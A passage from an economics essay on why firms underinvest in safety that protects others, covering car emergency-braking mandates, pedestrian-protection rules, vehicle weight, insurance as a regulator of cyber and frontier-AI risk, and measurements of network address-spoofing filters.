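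NHTSA's cost estimate makes the explanation harder to accept. The agency estimated that the standard would cost $354 million a year, mostly for better software, or about $24 per vehicle if Americans buy 15 million of them. The estimated benefit is 17 to 22 times as large. A carmaker would profit from meeting the standard voluntarily if it could recover 5 or 6% of the benefit from its customers. Owners of equipped cars probably get more than that share themselves by avoiding crashes.

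So either buyers do not pay for the protection they would get, or meeting the standard costs much more than $24. The first explanation is plausible because, as in the accident model, a firm can't charge extra for care that customers can't see. A buyer who sees "automatic emergency braking" on the specification sheets of two cars can't easily tell that one stops from 25 mph and the other from 60.

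There is also good evidence that the standard is expensive or difficult to meet. NHTSA itself called its requirements "technology-forcing", and Maheshri and colleagues write that no commercially available system satisfies them. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs about six times as much room to stop from 62 mph as from 25 mph and must detect the danger from much further away. A more sensitive system may also brake for no reason, which could cause a crash with the car behind. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, objected that NHTSA had underestimated the necessary changes to hardware and software.

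In November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the mandate's deadline to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that in preliminary tests, model year 2025 vehicles had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected".

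The hardest high-speed tests involve a vehicle ahead, and avoiding that crash protects the buyer too. If low benefit to buyers fully explained the failures, carmakers should have done better on those tests than on the ones with pedestrians in the dark. NHTSA's announcement gives no pass rates for the two, so we can't compare them properly, but failures in both suggest that difficulty is part of the problem.

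Difficulty and low private benefit can also work together. A technology progresses slowly when companies have little reason to invest in it, so slow progress by 2025 doesn't prove that faster progress was impossible. Carmakers also had reason to expect more time, because NHTSA had already announced in 2025 that it would propose a two-year delay, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Delays Implementing Updates to the Five-Star Safety Ratings Program (NCAP)*. The new date is close to what the Alliance, Honda, Nissan and Mitsubishi had requested, which was at least seven years from the final rule.

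Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, points out that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB. This argument is weak because a system that satisfies the pledge may fall far short of the standard. Its better argument is that the government is speeding up the approval of self-driving cars, which also have to brake automatically. But makers of self-driving cars can spend far more on sensors than the maker of a cheap family car.

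If every vehicle would have met the standard in 2029 and none would meet it early under the new deadline, the delay would lead to about 720 more deaths over the lifetimes of two years' worth of vehicles, roughly 480 of them pedestrians. The true number is probably lower, because carmakers will improve some models before the deadline. If NHTSA is right about the technology, the original deadline would not have prevented all of these deaths.

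### How pedestrian detection spread without a mandate

Pedestrian detection is the clearest counterexample to the idea that carmakers neglect people outside the car. No American law has yet required it, and the pledge did not mention it, but IIHS reports that today's AEB systems can typically detect pedestrians. It partly credits its own pedestrian test, introduced in 2019 and later extended to night-time driving. IIHS and an association of mutual insurers told NHTSA in comments on the braking rule that carmakers had made dramatic progress on pedestrian AEB in a short time.

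A rating can give buyers a private reason to pay for safety features that protect other people. IIHS requires a good pedestrian result for its Top Safety Pick award, so a buyer who chooses an award-winning car to protect their own family also rewards the carmaker for protecting pedestrians. This happens even if the buyer doesn't care about pedestrians or know about the test.

Insurers have their own reason to pay for such tests. When a driver injures a pedestrian, the driver's insurer often has to compensate the victim, so the insurance industry as a whole gains from pedestrian AEB even if no insurer offers a discount for it.

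The size of the ratings' effect is uncertain. IIHS has an interest in its programme's success, and it doesn't report what share of new cars could detect pedestrians in each year before and after 2019. Pedestrian detection was also becoming cheap, because the cameras and radar that detect cars can detect people too. A carmaker that had already installed them needed little more than new software, and even a small private benefit could justify that expense.

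Ratings also tend to leave some vehicles without a safety feature. NHTSA's ratings began to recommend electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, and later rear-view cameras, but each reached only about 70% of vehicles while its adoption depended on ratings. About 65% of new vehicles met the ratings programme's tests for braking behind another vehicle. Stability control mainly protects people in the car, while rear-view cameras mainly protect people behind it, so their similar adoption rates give no sign that who benefits made much difference. The comparison is rough, because many of the people cameras protect are the driver's own children.

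Detecting a pedestrian is also much easier than reliably stopping for one at 40 mph in the dark, so IIHS and NHTSA can both be right when IIHS cites the spread of detection and NHTSA cites failures in low light. Carmakers may have added as much pedestrian protection as the ratings rewarded without doing most of the harder work.

### Car fronts in Europe and the United States

The shape and stiffness of a car's front affect whether a pedestrian survives being hit. A bonnet can bend and absorb the blow if there is empty space between it and the engine. This protection does nothing for the people in the car, so it has almost no private benefit unless a law or a rating creates one.

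The European Union has required new types of car to pass pedestrian-protection tests since 2005. The United States has no such requirement. In September 2024 NHTSA proposed one, based on a global regulation that many countries have already adopted (NHTSA 2024). In the tests, devices representing the heads of children and adults would strike the bonnet at up to 25 mph. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save 67 lives a year. The proposal had not become a final rule as of early 2026.

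The main targets are pickups and large SUVs, which made up nearly a quarter of American passenger-vehicle sales in 2020. The trade publication CBT News reports that they do not meet the international standards. But carmakers sell many ordinary cars with the same design in Europe and America, and once a company has redesigned a bonnet for Europe, it has little reason to design a more dangerous one for America. European law has therefore probably protected some American pedestrians too.

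American ratings have also been slow to cover pedestrian protection. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice Crashworthiness Pedestrian Protection* (2024) adopted most of the methods of Euro NCAP, the European ratings programme, starting with model year 2026. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) postponed the change. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* (September 2026) reported the first results, in which 102 models from 10 manufacturers passed. Buyers can now see on NHTSA's website whether a model passed or failed, but PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026) reports that NHTSA wants to delay the updated overall ratings and window label by another two years.

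Car fronts show the effect of low private benefit more clearly than the braking standard does, because technical difficulty is less of an explanation. Carmakers have known for two decades how to build fronts that pass the European tests. They built them where the law required it, and the vehicles that lag behind are those designed mainly for a market without such a law.

The evidence is still not conclusive. A pickup's tall, blunt front may be more expensive to soften than a small car's, and some buyers like the look of it. NHTSA values a prevented death at about $12 million, so preventing 67 deaths a year is worth about $800 million annually. If changing the fronts cost more than that plus the value of the injuries prevented, carmakers would be right not to do it.

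### Drivers who use up the safety

A safety feature can also make things worse for outsiders. The economist Sam Peltzman (1975) argued that drivers respond to safer cars by driving less carefully, a form of moral hazard. If a seat belt halves the driver's risk of dying in a crash, and the driver then has 20% more crashes, the driver's overall risk of dying in a crash still falls by 40%. But the risk to pedestrians, whom the seat belt doesn't protect, rises by 20%.

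Pedestrian AEB is less exposed to this problem because it prevents the crash itself. IIHS estimated that it reduces pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27%. At 27%, drivers would need to take about 37% more risks before pedestrians were worse off than without it.

Peltzman found that riskier driving had reduced the benefits of seat belts. Winston, Maheshri and Fred Mannering reached a similar conclusion about airbags and antilock brakes in 2006. The new Texas study makes it unlikely that drivers cancel out the benefits of driver assistance. Its estimates come from real traffic, so they already include the effects of any extra texting or speeding, and crashes still fell by 11 to 14%. Owners did not drive noticeably more either.

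That rules out a complete offset for crashes involving equipped cars, but not a partial one, since the study doesn't measure how much safer the cars would have been if drivers hadn't changed how they drove. The study also doesn't show whether pedestrians bore any extra risk, which is the part of Peltzman's argument that matters most for external benefits.

### Heavier cars

A heavier car protects its occupants by shifting harm to the people it hits. If two 1,500 kg cars collide head-on at 50 km/h each, both stop, and the velocity of everyone inside changes by 50 km/h. If one car weighs 2,000 kg instead, its velocity changes by only 43 km/h, but the lighter car's changes by 57 km/h.

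If the risk of death grows with the fourth power of that change, the extra weight lowers the risk in the heavy car by 46% and raises it in the light one by 71%. The buyer is safer but the total risk is higher, so a market in which everyone shops for personal safety would produce cars that are too heavy. The extra weight displaces risk onto others, as happened when the Mexican thieves switched to unprotected cars, but here the harm to others can be larger than the buyer's gain.

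Anderson and Auffhammer (2014), in *Pounds That Kill*, examined real collisions and found that people are more likely to die when the vehicle that hits theirs is heavier. Maheshri and colleagues criticise such studies for including only vehicles that have crashed. People who choose heavy vehicles may drive in different places and ways, and crash data can't show how many crashes were avoided. Given the physics, extra weight very likely harms the other car's occupants, but the size of the effect is less certain.

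In Texas, rising vehicle weight seems to have affected road deaths more than driver assistance did. Using estimates from earlier research, Maheshri and colleagues calculated that the growth in weight from 2010 to 2018 would by itself have raised deaths by 6.4%, while the spread of driver assistance would have lowered them by 1.9%. About 85% of registered vehicles still had no driver assistance available at the end of the period, so its effect has probably grown since.

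American pedestrian deaths rose by 46% between 2010 and 2019, from 4,302 to 6,272, while the number of injured pedestrians changed little. Being hit by a car therefore seems to have become more deadly. Heavier vehicles with taller fronts could be one reason, but so could faster traffic or more walking after dark, and national totals are not enough to separate these causes.

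## What insurance prices reward

Car insurance already puts a price on some of the harm drivers do to others. When a driver injures a pedestrian or dents another car, the driver's liability insurer usually pays, and it recovers the money through all its customers' premiums. If a safety feature prevents such accidents and the insurer lowers the premium in response, protecting strangers also saves the car's owner money. An AI developer's safeguards could earn a return in the same way.

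### How a premium returns a benefit

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, writing for the Cato Institute in 2013, compare premiums that depend on how careful the customer is to a Pigouvian tax. The insurer works out how much a precaution lowers expected losses and takes that amount off the premium. Each customer then decides whether the precaution is worth its cost. Competition gives insurers a reason to do this, because an insurer that finds a cheap way to prevent losses can undercut its rivals.

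This works best where the insurer can follow one customer's losses over time. Insurers that cover workplace injuries base an employer's premium partly on its past claims, and Ben-Shahar and Logue cite some direct evidence that this has made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms. Health insurers, by contrast, don't know whether a customer's ladder is safe or dangerous, so they charge the same either way.

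An insurer also has reason to reward preventing a harm only if it would have to pay for that harm. Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), a set of comments on a state policy report, objects to the idea that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they impose. If the law doesn't make a company pay for a harm, its liability insurer doesn't pay either.

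Suppose an AI company has a 2% chance each year of an accident that does $100 million of harm to outsiders. Courts would make it pay $60 million. The other $40 million is spread over so many people that nobody sues. The company's insurance pays the first $50 million of damages, and the premium equals the insurer's expected payments. A safeguard that costs $450,000 a year would halve the chance of the accident, which prevents $1 million of expected harm a year. What the company gets back depends on its finances and on how the insurer sets the premium:

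| Situation | Saved on premiums | Saved on damages it pays itself | Does the safeguard pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, can pay $60 million | – | $600,000 | Yes |
| No insurance, owns only $10 million | – | $100,000 | No |
| Insured, premium falls by the full saving | $500,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| Insured, premium falls by 40% of the saving | $200,000 | $100,000 | No |
| Insured, premium ignores the safeguard | $0 | $100,000 | No |

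No row includes the $400,000 of harm that never reaches a court, so the company gets only 60% of the benefit even if its premium is perfectly accurate.

Insurance doesn't strengthen the incentive for a company that can pay its debts, and if the insurer doesn't notice the safeguard, insurance removes most of that incentive, which is ordinary moral hazard. For the company with $10 million, an accurate premium raises the return on the safeguard from $100,000 to $600,000. This is how compulsory cover could make small Texas oil drillers more careful. But the company with $10 million would not choose to buy the policy, because it would pay $1 million a year to cover damages it could mostly escape through bankruptcy.

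In the fourth row, the insurer keeps $300,000 a year. It may have to give that up when the policy renews, but only if a rival insurer can also see the safeguard.

A policy limit weakens the incentive just as bankruptcy does. An insurer with a $50 million limit pays the same amount whether an accident does $100 million of harm or $500 million, so the premium doesn't reward reducing harm above the limit.

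### Gains that other policyholders share

Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurance can also reward precautions that protect other customers of the same insurer. Their example is LoJack, a hidden tracker that makes stealing any car riskier. They say insurers often give drivers who have it a 20% discount, because an insurer benefits when all the cars it covers are less likely to be stolen.

The example is weaker than it looks, because the discounts were worth far less than LoJack's benefit to other car owners.

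Competition is one reason insurers don't invest more in safety. If an insurer pays to make its customers safer, a rival that paid nothing can offer those customers a lower premium. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites research, including a study of public housing insurers in Switzerland, in which insurers with a monopoly invested more in preventing losses. American car insurers partly avoided the problem by jointly funding crash research.

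Liability insurance can also be a costly way to buy safety. Law professor Mark Geistfeld points out, in an abstract reproduced on LexBlog, that many accident victims already have health insurance. If companies also insure against the same injuries, customers pay for the duplicate coverage through higher prices, and a stricter liability rule could cost them more than the added safety is worth. This applies mainly to product accidents, because a bystander who never buys the product doesn't pay its higher price.

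### Crash avoidance and monitored drivers

Insurance claims separate harm to the owner from harm to others more clearly than most crash records do, because different parts of a policy cover them. The Highway Loss Data Institute, the claims-research arm of IIHS, found that cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB) had 14% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles and 24% fewer for injuries to people in other vehicles than cars without it. The reduction in claims for damage to the equipped car was much smaller, partly because that coverage also pays for many accidents AEB does not prevent, such as sliding off an icy road.

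The Texas study of driver assistance provided little evidence about benefits to people outside the equipped car, and these results fill that gap. Preventing losses to those people also saves the car owner's insurer money.

Repair costs reduce the saving. AEB needs cameras and radar, often behind the windscreen or the bumper, and a small collision can break them or knock them out of alignment. In 2023, the motoring organisation AAA found that driver-assistance parts made up on average more than a third of the repair bill for the types of damage it examined.

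Suppose an owner pays $300 a year to cover injuries to others, $200 for damage to other people's property and $500 for damage to their own car. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) would lower the injury premium by $72 and the property premium by $28. If claims for the owner's car became 3% rarer but 12% more expensive, the premium for that car would rise by about $43, and the owner would save $57 instead of $100.

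Advertised discounts are a poor guide to whether the owner receives even that saving. Insurers base their rates for each model partly on its past claims, so automatic emergency braking (AEB) can lower premiums without an advertised discount, but only after the claims have come in. If AEB is optional and the insurer can't tell which cars have it, owners who paid for it share the saving with owners who didn't. Increases in other costs can also hide the saving completely. American car insurance prices rose by about a fifth in the year to early 2024, when nearly every new car had AEB.

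The carmaker decides how well the system brakes but receives nothing from the insurer. It gains only if buyers think about future premiums when they choose a car.

Insurers also pay only up to the policy limit, and many American states require drivers to carry only $25,000 of cover for one person's injuries. The federal government values a prevented death at about $12 million, so a driver with the minimum policy pays a premium that reflects about 0.2% of the harm from killing a pedestrian.

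The evidence on rewards for careful driving is better. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied a large American insurer that offered drivers a possible discount on future premiums if they let it track their driving for a short period. Safer drivers were more likely to accept, and those who accepted became about 30% safer while they were being tracked. The change in driving is the important result here, because attracting safe drivers from rival insurers does not prevent crashes.

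Most drivers turned the offer down, and the insurer had to give large discounts to get the others to join. Those who joined also knew that the insurer was monitoring them and for how long. The result is good evidence that people respond when a premium depends on something the insurer can measure, but weaker evidence that they stay careful after the monitoring stops.

### Cyber insurance

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. The hope was that insurers would do for computer security what they had done for fire safety, by learning from claims which precautions worked and giving discounts for them. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that the cyber insurance market grew but insurers never did this.

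Most cyber insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. They ask about security, but mainly through questionnaires. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) even if a few old accounts lack it, and an attacker can get in through those accounts. Closer inspection costs money and annoys customers, who can go to an insurer that asks fewer questions. A company that improves its security therefore often pays the same premium as before, as in the last row of the worked example.

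Insurers also had trouble learning from their own claims. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how the lawyers insurers hire after a breach sometimes don't want a record of which protections were in place, since the victims could use it in court. Not keeping that record lowers the insurer's legal costs, but it also leaves the insurer without the information it would need to prevent the next breach.

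Multi-factor authentication is the strongest counterexample. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with helping to make it standard. An insurer can have this effect by refusing to cover companies that don't use multi-factor authentication, without needing to calculate a discount.

Newer claims data also suggest that insurers could price security better than they used to. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan matched companies' questionnaire answers with its claims records. Companies that had hardened their systems, for example by switching off unneeded functions, were less than a fifth as likely to suffer a successful attack as those that had not. Companies that used multi-factor authentication were only about 30% less likely to suffer one than those that did not. Coalition, an insurer that scans its customers' networks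 from outside, reported in 2024 that customers with one type of Cisco firewall exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim.

So the questionnaires contain useful information, and some insurers no longer depend on them. But companies that harden their systems probably do many other things well, so these comparisons exaggerate what hardening achieves. The measure that insurers are best known for demanding also has one of the weaker links to fewer attacks, which fits Schwarcz and Wolff's complaint that insurers don't know what to require. Their own case also has a gap, because they rely on how insurers behave and don't compare breaches at insured companies with those at similar uninsured ones.

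Cyber insurers have mostly made money. In 2017 two large attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, together cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32% of the premiums they collected that year. Claims then jumped in 2020 and 2021 as ransomware spread, and many customers saw their premiums double or triple. Schwarcz and Wolff take this jump as proof of how little insurers understood the risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* attributes it to the pandemic, which hardly anyone had foreseen and which sent employees home to poorly protected computers. Whichever explanation is right, an insurer can stay in business by predicting its total claims well, even if it has no idea which of its customers are careful.

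### What AI insurance covers in 2026

Most companies' existing insurance was written before generative AI spread, and insurers and their customers generally assume that it covers AI. But *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington policy institute CSIS, reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed to exclude AI in 2026. By April, state regulators had approved over 80% of these requests. Approval lets insurers use the exclusions but doesn't require them to, so the effect will depend on how insurers use them as policies come up for renewal.

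CSIS sees this as a threat to AI adoption, and thinks insurers are regulating AI by withdrawing coverage for it. The effect on safety is less clear. A large company that loses its coverage bears its own AI losses and has more reason to be careful, as in the first row of the worked example, but a small company may go ahead without insurance and leave the people it harms uncompensated.

Specialist insurers offer some cover for AI risks. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026. Beazley's underwriters ask customers how they govern their AI systems before insuring those customers, and Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines insurance with a safety standard for AI agents. Tying cover to an inspection or a standard addresses the main weakness of cyber insurance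 if the test measures something that matters. However, these policies are capped at $25 million to $50 million per customer and mostly cover losses to the businesses that use AI and to their customers.

Frontier developers can't buy nearly as much insurance as they might need. According to CSIS, OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to about $300 million. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case, and has reportedly considered using investors' money for future settlements. A developer that pays its own damages has a direct reason to avoid them, even without an insurer, as long as it can afford to pay. Developers' contracts also cap what they owe business customers, so the companies that deploy the models bear part of the loss.

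Catastrophes are the least insured risks. Standard policies almost always exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure.

### The case for a narrow mandate

Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurance could improve safety most in the area where it is now missing. Trout works with AIUC, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, although he states that the company did not fund the research. He also made the case for insurance with two AIUC co-founders, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*.

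Under Trout's framework, published in December 2025, insurance makes people safer overall only if two conditions hold. Companies must be taking far less care than they should before they buy insurance, and the insurer must do enough to close that gap, with its efforts to prevent losses outweighing the moral hazard that its cover creates.

The first gap is usually small for product accidents, because customers avoid unreliable products. It is also smaller when accidents are frequent, because companies learn from them how much damage their mistakes do. Neither correction applies to a rare catastrophe that harms bystanders. Trout adds several reasons to expect AI developers in particular to neglect this risk. They are racing for market share, and competitors would get much of the benefit of their safety research. One developer's disaster could turn the public against all of them, so each can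 free-ride on the others' caution. And the developer that moves fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger.

An insurer that covers all the leading developers has no stake in which of them wins the race, and it can spread the cost of safety research across them. Regulators also require insurers to prepare for very bad years. In the European Union, for example, an insurer must hold enough capital to survive 99.5% of the years it can reasonably foresee.

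Trout doesn't think the main problem is that developers are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they would owe. The largest could pay $20 billion, which he takes as roughly the most that insurers could cover for one company. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave much differently if they had to keep that much cash in reserve. Anthropic's valuation has since risen far above the $60 billion in his figures, which strengthens his point, though not for a catastrophe that costs trillions.

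Developers won't buy enough cover by choice, so Trout proposes a mandate. He contrasts it with a version that he thinks would achieve almost nothing:

| | Broad mandate | Trout's narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Many, including small and frequent ones | Specific catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
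| Exclusions for catastrophes | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Who may provide the cover | Almost any insurer, including the developer's own subsidiary | Only highly rated insurers, and no such subsidiaries |

Under the broad mandate, insurers would wait for claims and adjust their prices afterwards, as they did in cyber insurance. They can't do that when the first claim could be for $2 billion. No ordinary insurer would want to write such a policy alone, so Trout expects the mandate to produce a single specialised insurer. He would prefer a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers, because the developers would keep the savings from preventing losses and could send it their engineers. If the developers failed to set one up, the government could make insurance companies form a joint pool.

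Trout sees little need to mandate insurance for small and medium product accidents, for which AIUC and others already sell cover. That counts in his favour, but his proposal would still make AI insurance a much larger business.

The premium alone would be a weak incentive. Suppose a safeguard halves the yearly chance of a $5 trillion disaster, from 1% to 0.5%. The expected harm falls by $25 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payment on a $2 billion policy falls by only $10 million. Even if the insurer passes on the whole saving, the developer gets back 0.04% of the benefit. Trout's plan therefore depends on what else the insurer does. An insurer that could lose $2 billion has good reason to inspect the developer, pay for research and refuse to insure a reckless one, and any of these might prevent the whole $5 trillion loss.

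*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) proposes making developers pay for uninsurable risks through *punitive damages*, which a court can award on top of compensation for the victim's losses. If an AI system did modest harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe, the developer would pay for the risk it took as well as the damage done. This would put a price on disasters too large for anyone to pay for afterwards, but only if a smaller accident of a similar kind happened first, and a court would have to estimate how close that accident came to being much worse. Some of the paper's contributors work for the insurer Aioi.

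### What nuclear insurers did

American electricity companies were unwilling to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, and in the 1950s nobody sold it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made insurance compulsory, channelled liability and promised government money for losses above the insured amount. Insurers responded by forming the pool now called American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge when it finds problems.

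Nuclear insurance prices may have contained better information than the official forecasts. A 1981 study inferred from the premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. A government-commissioned report had put it at once in 20,000. When the nuclear regulator checked against actual events in 1992, the insurers' figure was closer. This may have been partly luck, since insurers charge extra for risks they don't understand, which makes their implied estimates look pessimistic. But pessimism was the right response to a new technology with hardly any accident record.

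The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island happened at a plant that the pool insured, which is harder to reconcile with Trout's argument. The industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, only after the accident. The mutual accepts only the institute's members and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. Trout concludes that mutuals are better than investor-owned insurers at making an industry police itself.

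However, the nuclear mutual mainly covers damage to its members' own plants and the cost of replacing lost electricity, which are private losses that owners already have strong reasons to avoid. The investor-owned pool covers harm to the public, which is the kind of harm that a mandate for AI would target. Preventing a meltdown protects both the owners and the public, so the mutual's inspections probably benefit the public too. But an AI model can harm the public without damaging the developer's data centres, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

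The nuclear industry also had a regulator that could shut plants down. The institute once forced out a company's top executives by passing damaging information to that regulator. The pool's capacity has stayed limited, and its maximum cover, adjusted for inflation, is not substantially higher than in 1957.

### Can anyone price the risk?

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to repeat the failures of cyber insurance. Companies don't have to report most AI incidents, and a victim of a cyberattack may never learn that AI wrote the malicious code. Few insurers employ people who can assess a frontier model. There is little agreement on which safeguards work best, and a fault in one widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and frequent enough for insurers to count.

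Trout concedes that pricing will be difficult but argues that a government agency would have the same difficulty. Schwarcz and Wolff largely accept this but still prefer regulation, because a regulator can order companies to report incidents and run tests, whereas insurers have reasons to minimize both.

Trout's second reply is that insurers can require particular precautions without pricing them. For example, they could require protection against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. This approach worked for multi-factor authentication, but it requires someone to know which precautions are effective, and that is disputed for the worst AI risks.

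He also argues that a crude premium is still useful if it rises with the size of a developer's operations, because it discourages the developer from expanding too fast, even if it does nothing to make each model safer. But the likely premiums are too small to slow down a company that is racing its competitors. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6 to 10% of the maximum payout for policies of a few hundred million dollars. At the same rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. OpenAI expected revenue of $13 billion in 2025, so even the higher figure would have been about 1.5% of its revenue.

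His best evidence is that insurers have coped fairly well with dangers they knew about but couldn't measure precisely, such as reactor accidents and the effect of pandemics on life insurance, but badly with dangers they hadn't considered. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Afterwards, Chicago's O'Hare airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Insurers at least know to consider an AI-assisted biological attack, but a new technology probably has more failures that nobody has imagined than an old one does.

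Liability law affects how a specialised insurer would use its expertise. Under a negligence rule, courts tend to compare a company with the rest of its industry. A single insurer covering the whole industry could then limit its payments by keeping the usual standard low, and Trout acknowledges that it would have less interest in research that raised the standard. Strict liability removes this incentive, because the insurer pays for the harm whatever the standard is. It also reduces the gain from hiring lawyers to hide what went wrong.

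Better records of AI incidents would help insurers and regulators. CSIS proposes a national database modelled on aviation's safety reporting system. In cybersecurity, Congress did not require companies that run critical infrastructure to report incidents until 2022, two decades after the first state law on data breaches. For AI catastrophes, there would be no past losses to record, so near misses would be the most useful entries. Developers have the least reason to reveal these to the insurer that sets their premiums.

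## Internet measurements of security that protects others

Researchers can often test over the internet whether a company has taken a security precaution, whereas insurers have to rely largely on what their customers tell them. Some of these precautions protect the company, while others mainly protect strangers. If companies invest only for their own benefit, the precautions that protect the company should be much more common.

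### False return addresses

Every packet of data on the internet carries a return address, which the sender can falsify. Attackers use this to overwhelm websites by sending small requests to thousands of poorly configured servers with the victim's address as the return address. The servers send their replies, which can be much larger than the requests, to the victim. If a 60-byte request produces a 3,000-byte reply, an attacker who can send 1 gigabit per second of requests can direct 50 gigabits per second at the victim. In 2018 such an attack on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, reached 1.35 terabits per second.

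Network operators can prevent these attacks with *source address validation*, a filter that drops outgoing packets whose return address does not belong to the network. Almost all of the benefit goes to others. The operator pays for the filter and risks blocking legitimate traffic by mistake, but remains just as exposed to attacks from networks that don't filter. Its reputation doesn't improve either, because customers can't see whether it filters.

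Luckie, Beverly and colleagues (2019), in *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation*, describe the Spoofer project, which has measured this kind of filtering since 2005. Volunteers install a program that sends packets with false return addresses to the project's servers. If the packets arrive, that part of the network has no effective filter. Many home routers replace the return address and so hide what the provider does, which makes tests without such a router the most informative. The latest figures come from CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing*, a page kept by the research centre that runs Spoofer:

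| IPv4 tests without an address-rewriting router | One week in May 2006 | Year to August 2019 | Year to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks with at least one gap | 20% | 31% | 26% |
| Blocks of 256 addresses with a gap | 18% | 15% | 15% |

Luckie and colleagues concluded that filtering had not generally improved between 2006 and 2019, and the newest figures are not much better. The rows for networks and blocks differ partly because volunteers now test more parts of each network and so are more likely to find a gap in its filtering. Volunteers also tend to care about security, so the networks they use may filter more than most.

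This is roughly what one would expect of a measure with almost no private benefit, except that no one found a gap in about three quarters of the networks. The low cost of filtering is probably part of the reason. For example, the technical standard for cable modems includes tools that tie each customer to a single address. Some operators may also filter because others in their profession expect it.

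### Promises and reminders

If operators leave gaps because they don't know about them, telling them should help. Between 2016 and 2018 the Spoofer team sent 1,877 private emails to operators whose networks had failed the test, but saw no corresponding bursts of repairs. In April 2018 it also began posting monthly lists of failing networks on operators' public mailing lists. Repairs then rose from about 11 a month to about 22. But by August 2019 the team had seen repairs in only 352 address blocks, and no sign of repair in 4,480 others. The lists still appear, and CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026) names six networks in the United States and Canada that seem to have closed a gap that month.

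The doubling in 2018 looked like evidence that public embarrassment works. *Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators* (Lone, Frik and colleagues, 2022) tested this in a randomised trial with 2,320 operators. Some operators received a private email, others received a message through a national computer emergency team or a public mailing list, and a control group received nothing. Some messages also compared the operator with its peers or appealed to reciprocity.

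None of the messages clearly worked. About 32% of operators appeared to fix the problem, both in the control group and in each group that received a version of the message. Only the public mailing list in Brazil did better than no message, and with so many comparisons, one narrow result like that could easily be chance. The researchers detected gaps through misconfigured devices inside each network, so an apparent repair sometimes meant only that someone had switched a device off, but that would have happened equally often in every group. Since the control group appeared to improve without any message, some of the improvement in 2018 would probably have happened without the public lists.

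Telling operators about a problem can work better when the problem threatens them. Luckie and colleagues cite an experiment by Frank Li and colleagues (2016), in which detailed warnings about security flaws led 11% more of the people contacted to act than in the control group. Effort may also affect how operators respond, because setting up address filters is more complicated than many other repairs.

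Public promises have not achieved much either. By August 2019, 159 organisations in MANRS, an industry initiative on routing security, had committed to filtering. Volunteers behind a home or office router found filtering gaps in 25% of the member networks they tested, compared with 22% of all networks. In tests without such a router, which operators probably ran themselves, only 11% of members had a gap. Some members may have fixed only the part of the network they tested.

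### A filter that protects its owner

*Inbound* filtering applies the same technique to packets arriving from outside a network, dropping those with a source address inside it. Without this filter, an attacker can pose as one of the network's own computers. The attacker can then, for example, plant false entries in the server that looks up website addresses for the network's users, so that someone who types in their bank's address ends up on a fake site. The operator and its customers get most of the benefit of inbound filtering.

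Inbound filtering, which protects the network itself, is nonetheless less common than outbound filtering, which protects others. In the year to August 2019, Luckie and colleagues found gaps in inbound filtering in 67% of the networks tested and gaps in outbound filtering in 31%. This contradicts the simple prediction that companies protect themselves first.

Korczyński, Nosyk and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Forget to Lock the Front Door!*, found the same pattern with a different method. They sent requests to addresses across the internet, each with a return address that seemed to belong to a neighbouring computer. At least part of 32,673 networks, about half of all those on the internet, let such requests in. The researchers also had results in both directions for 559 address blocks:

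| Filtering missing | Address blocks |
|---|---|
| Inbound only | 298 |
| Outbound only | 15 |

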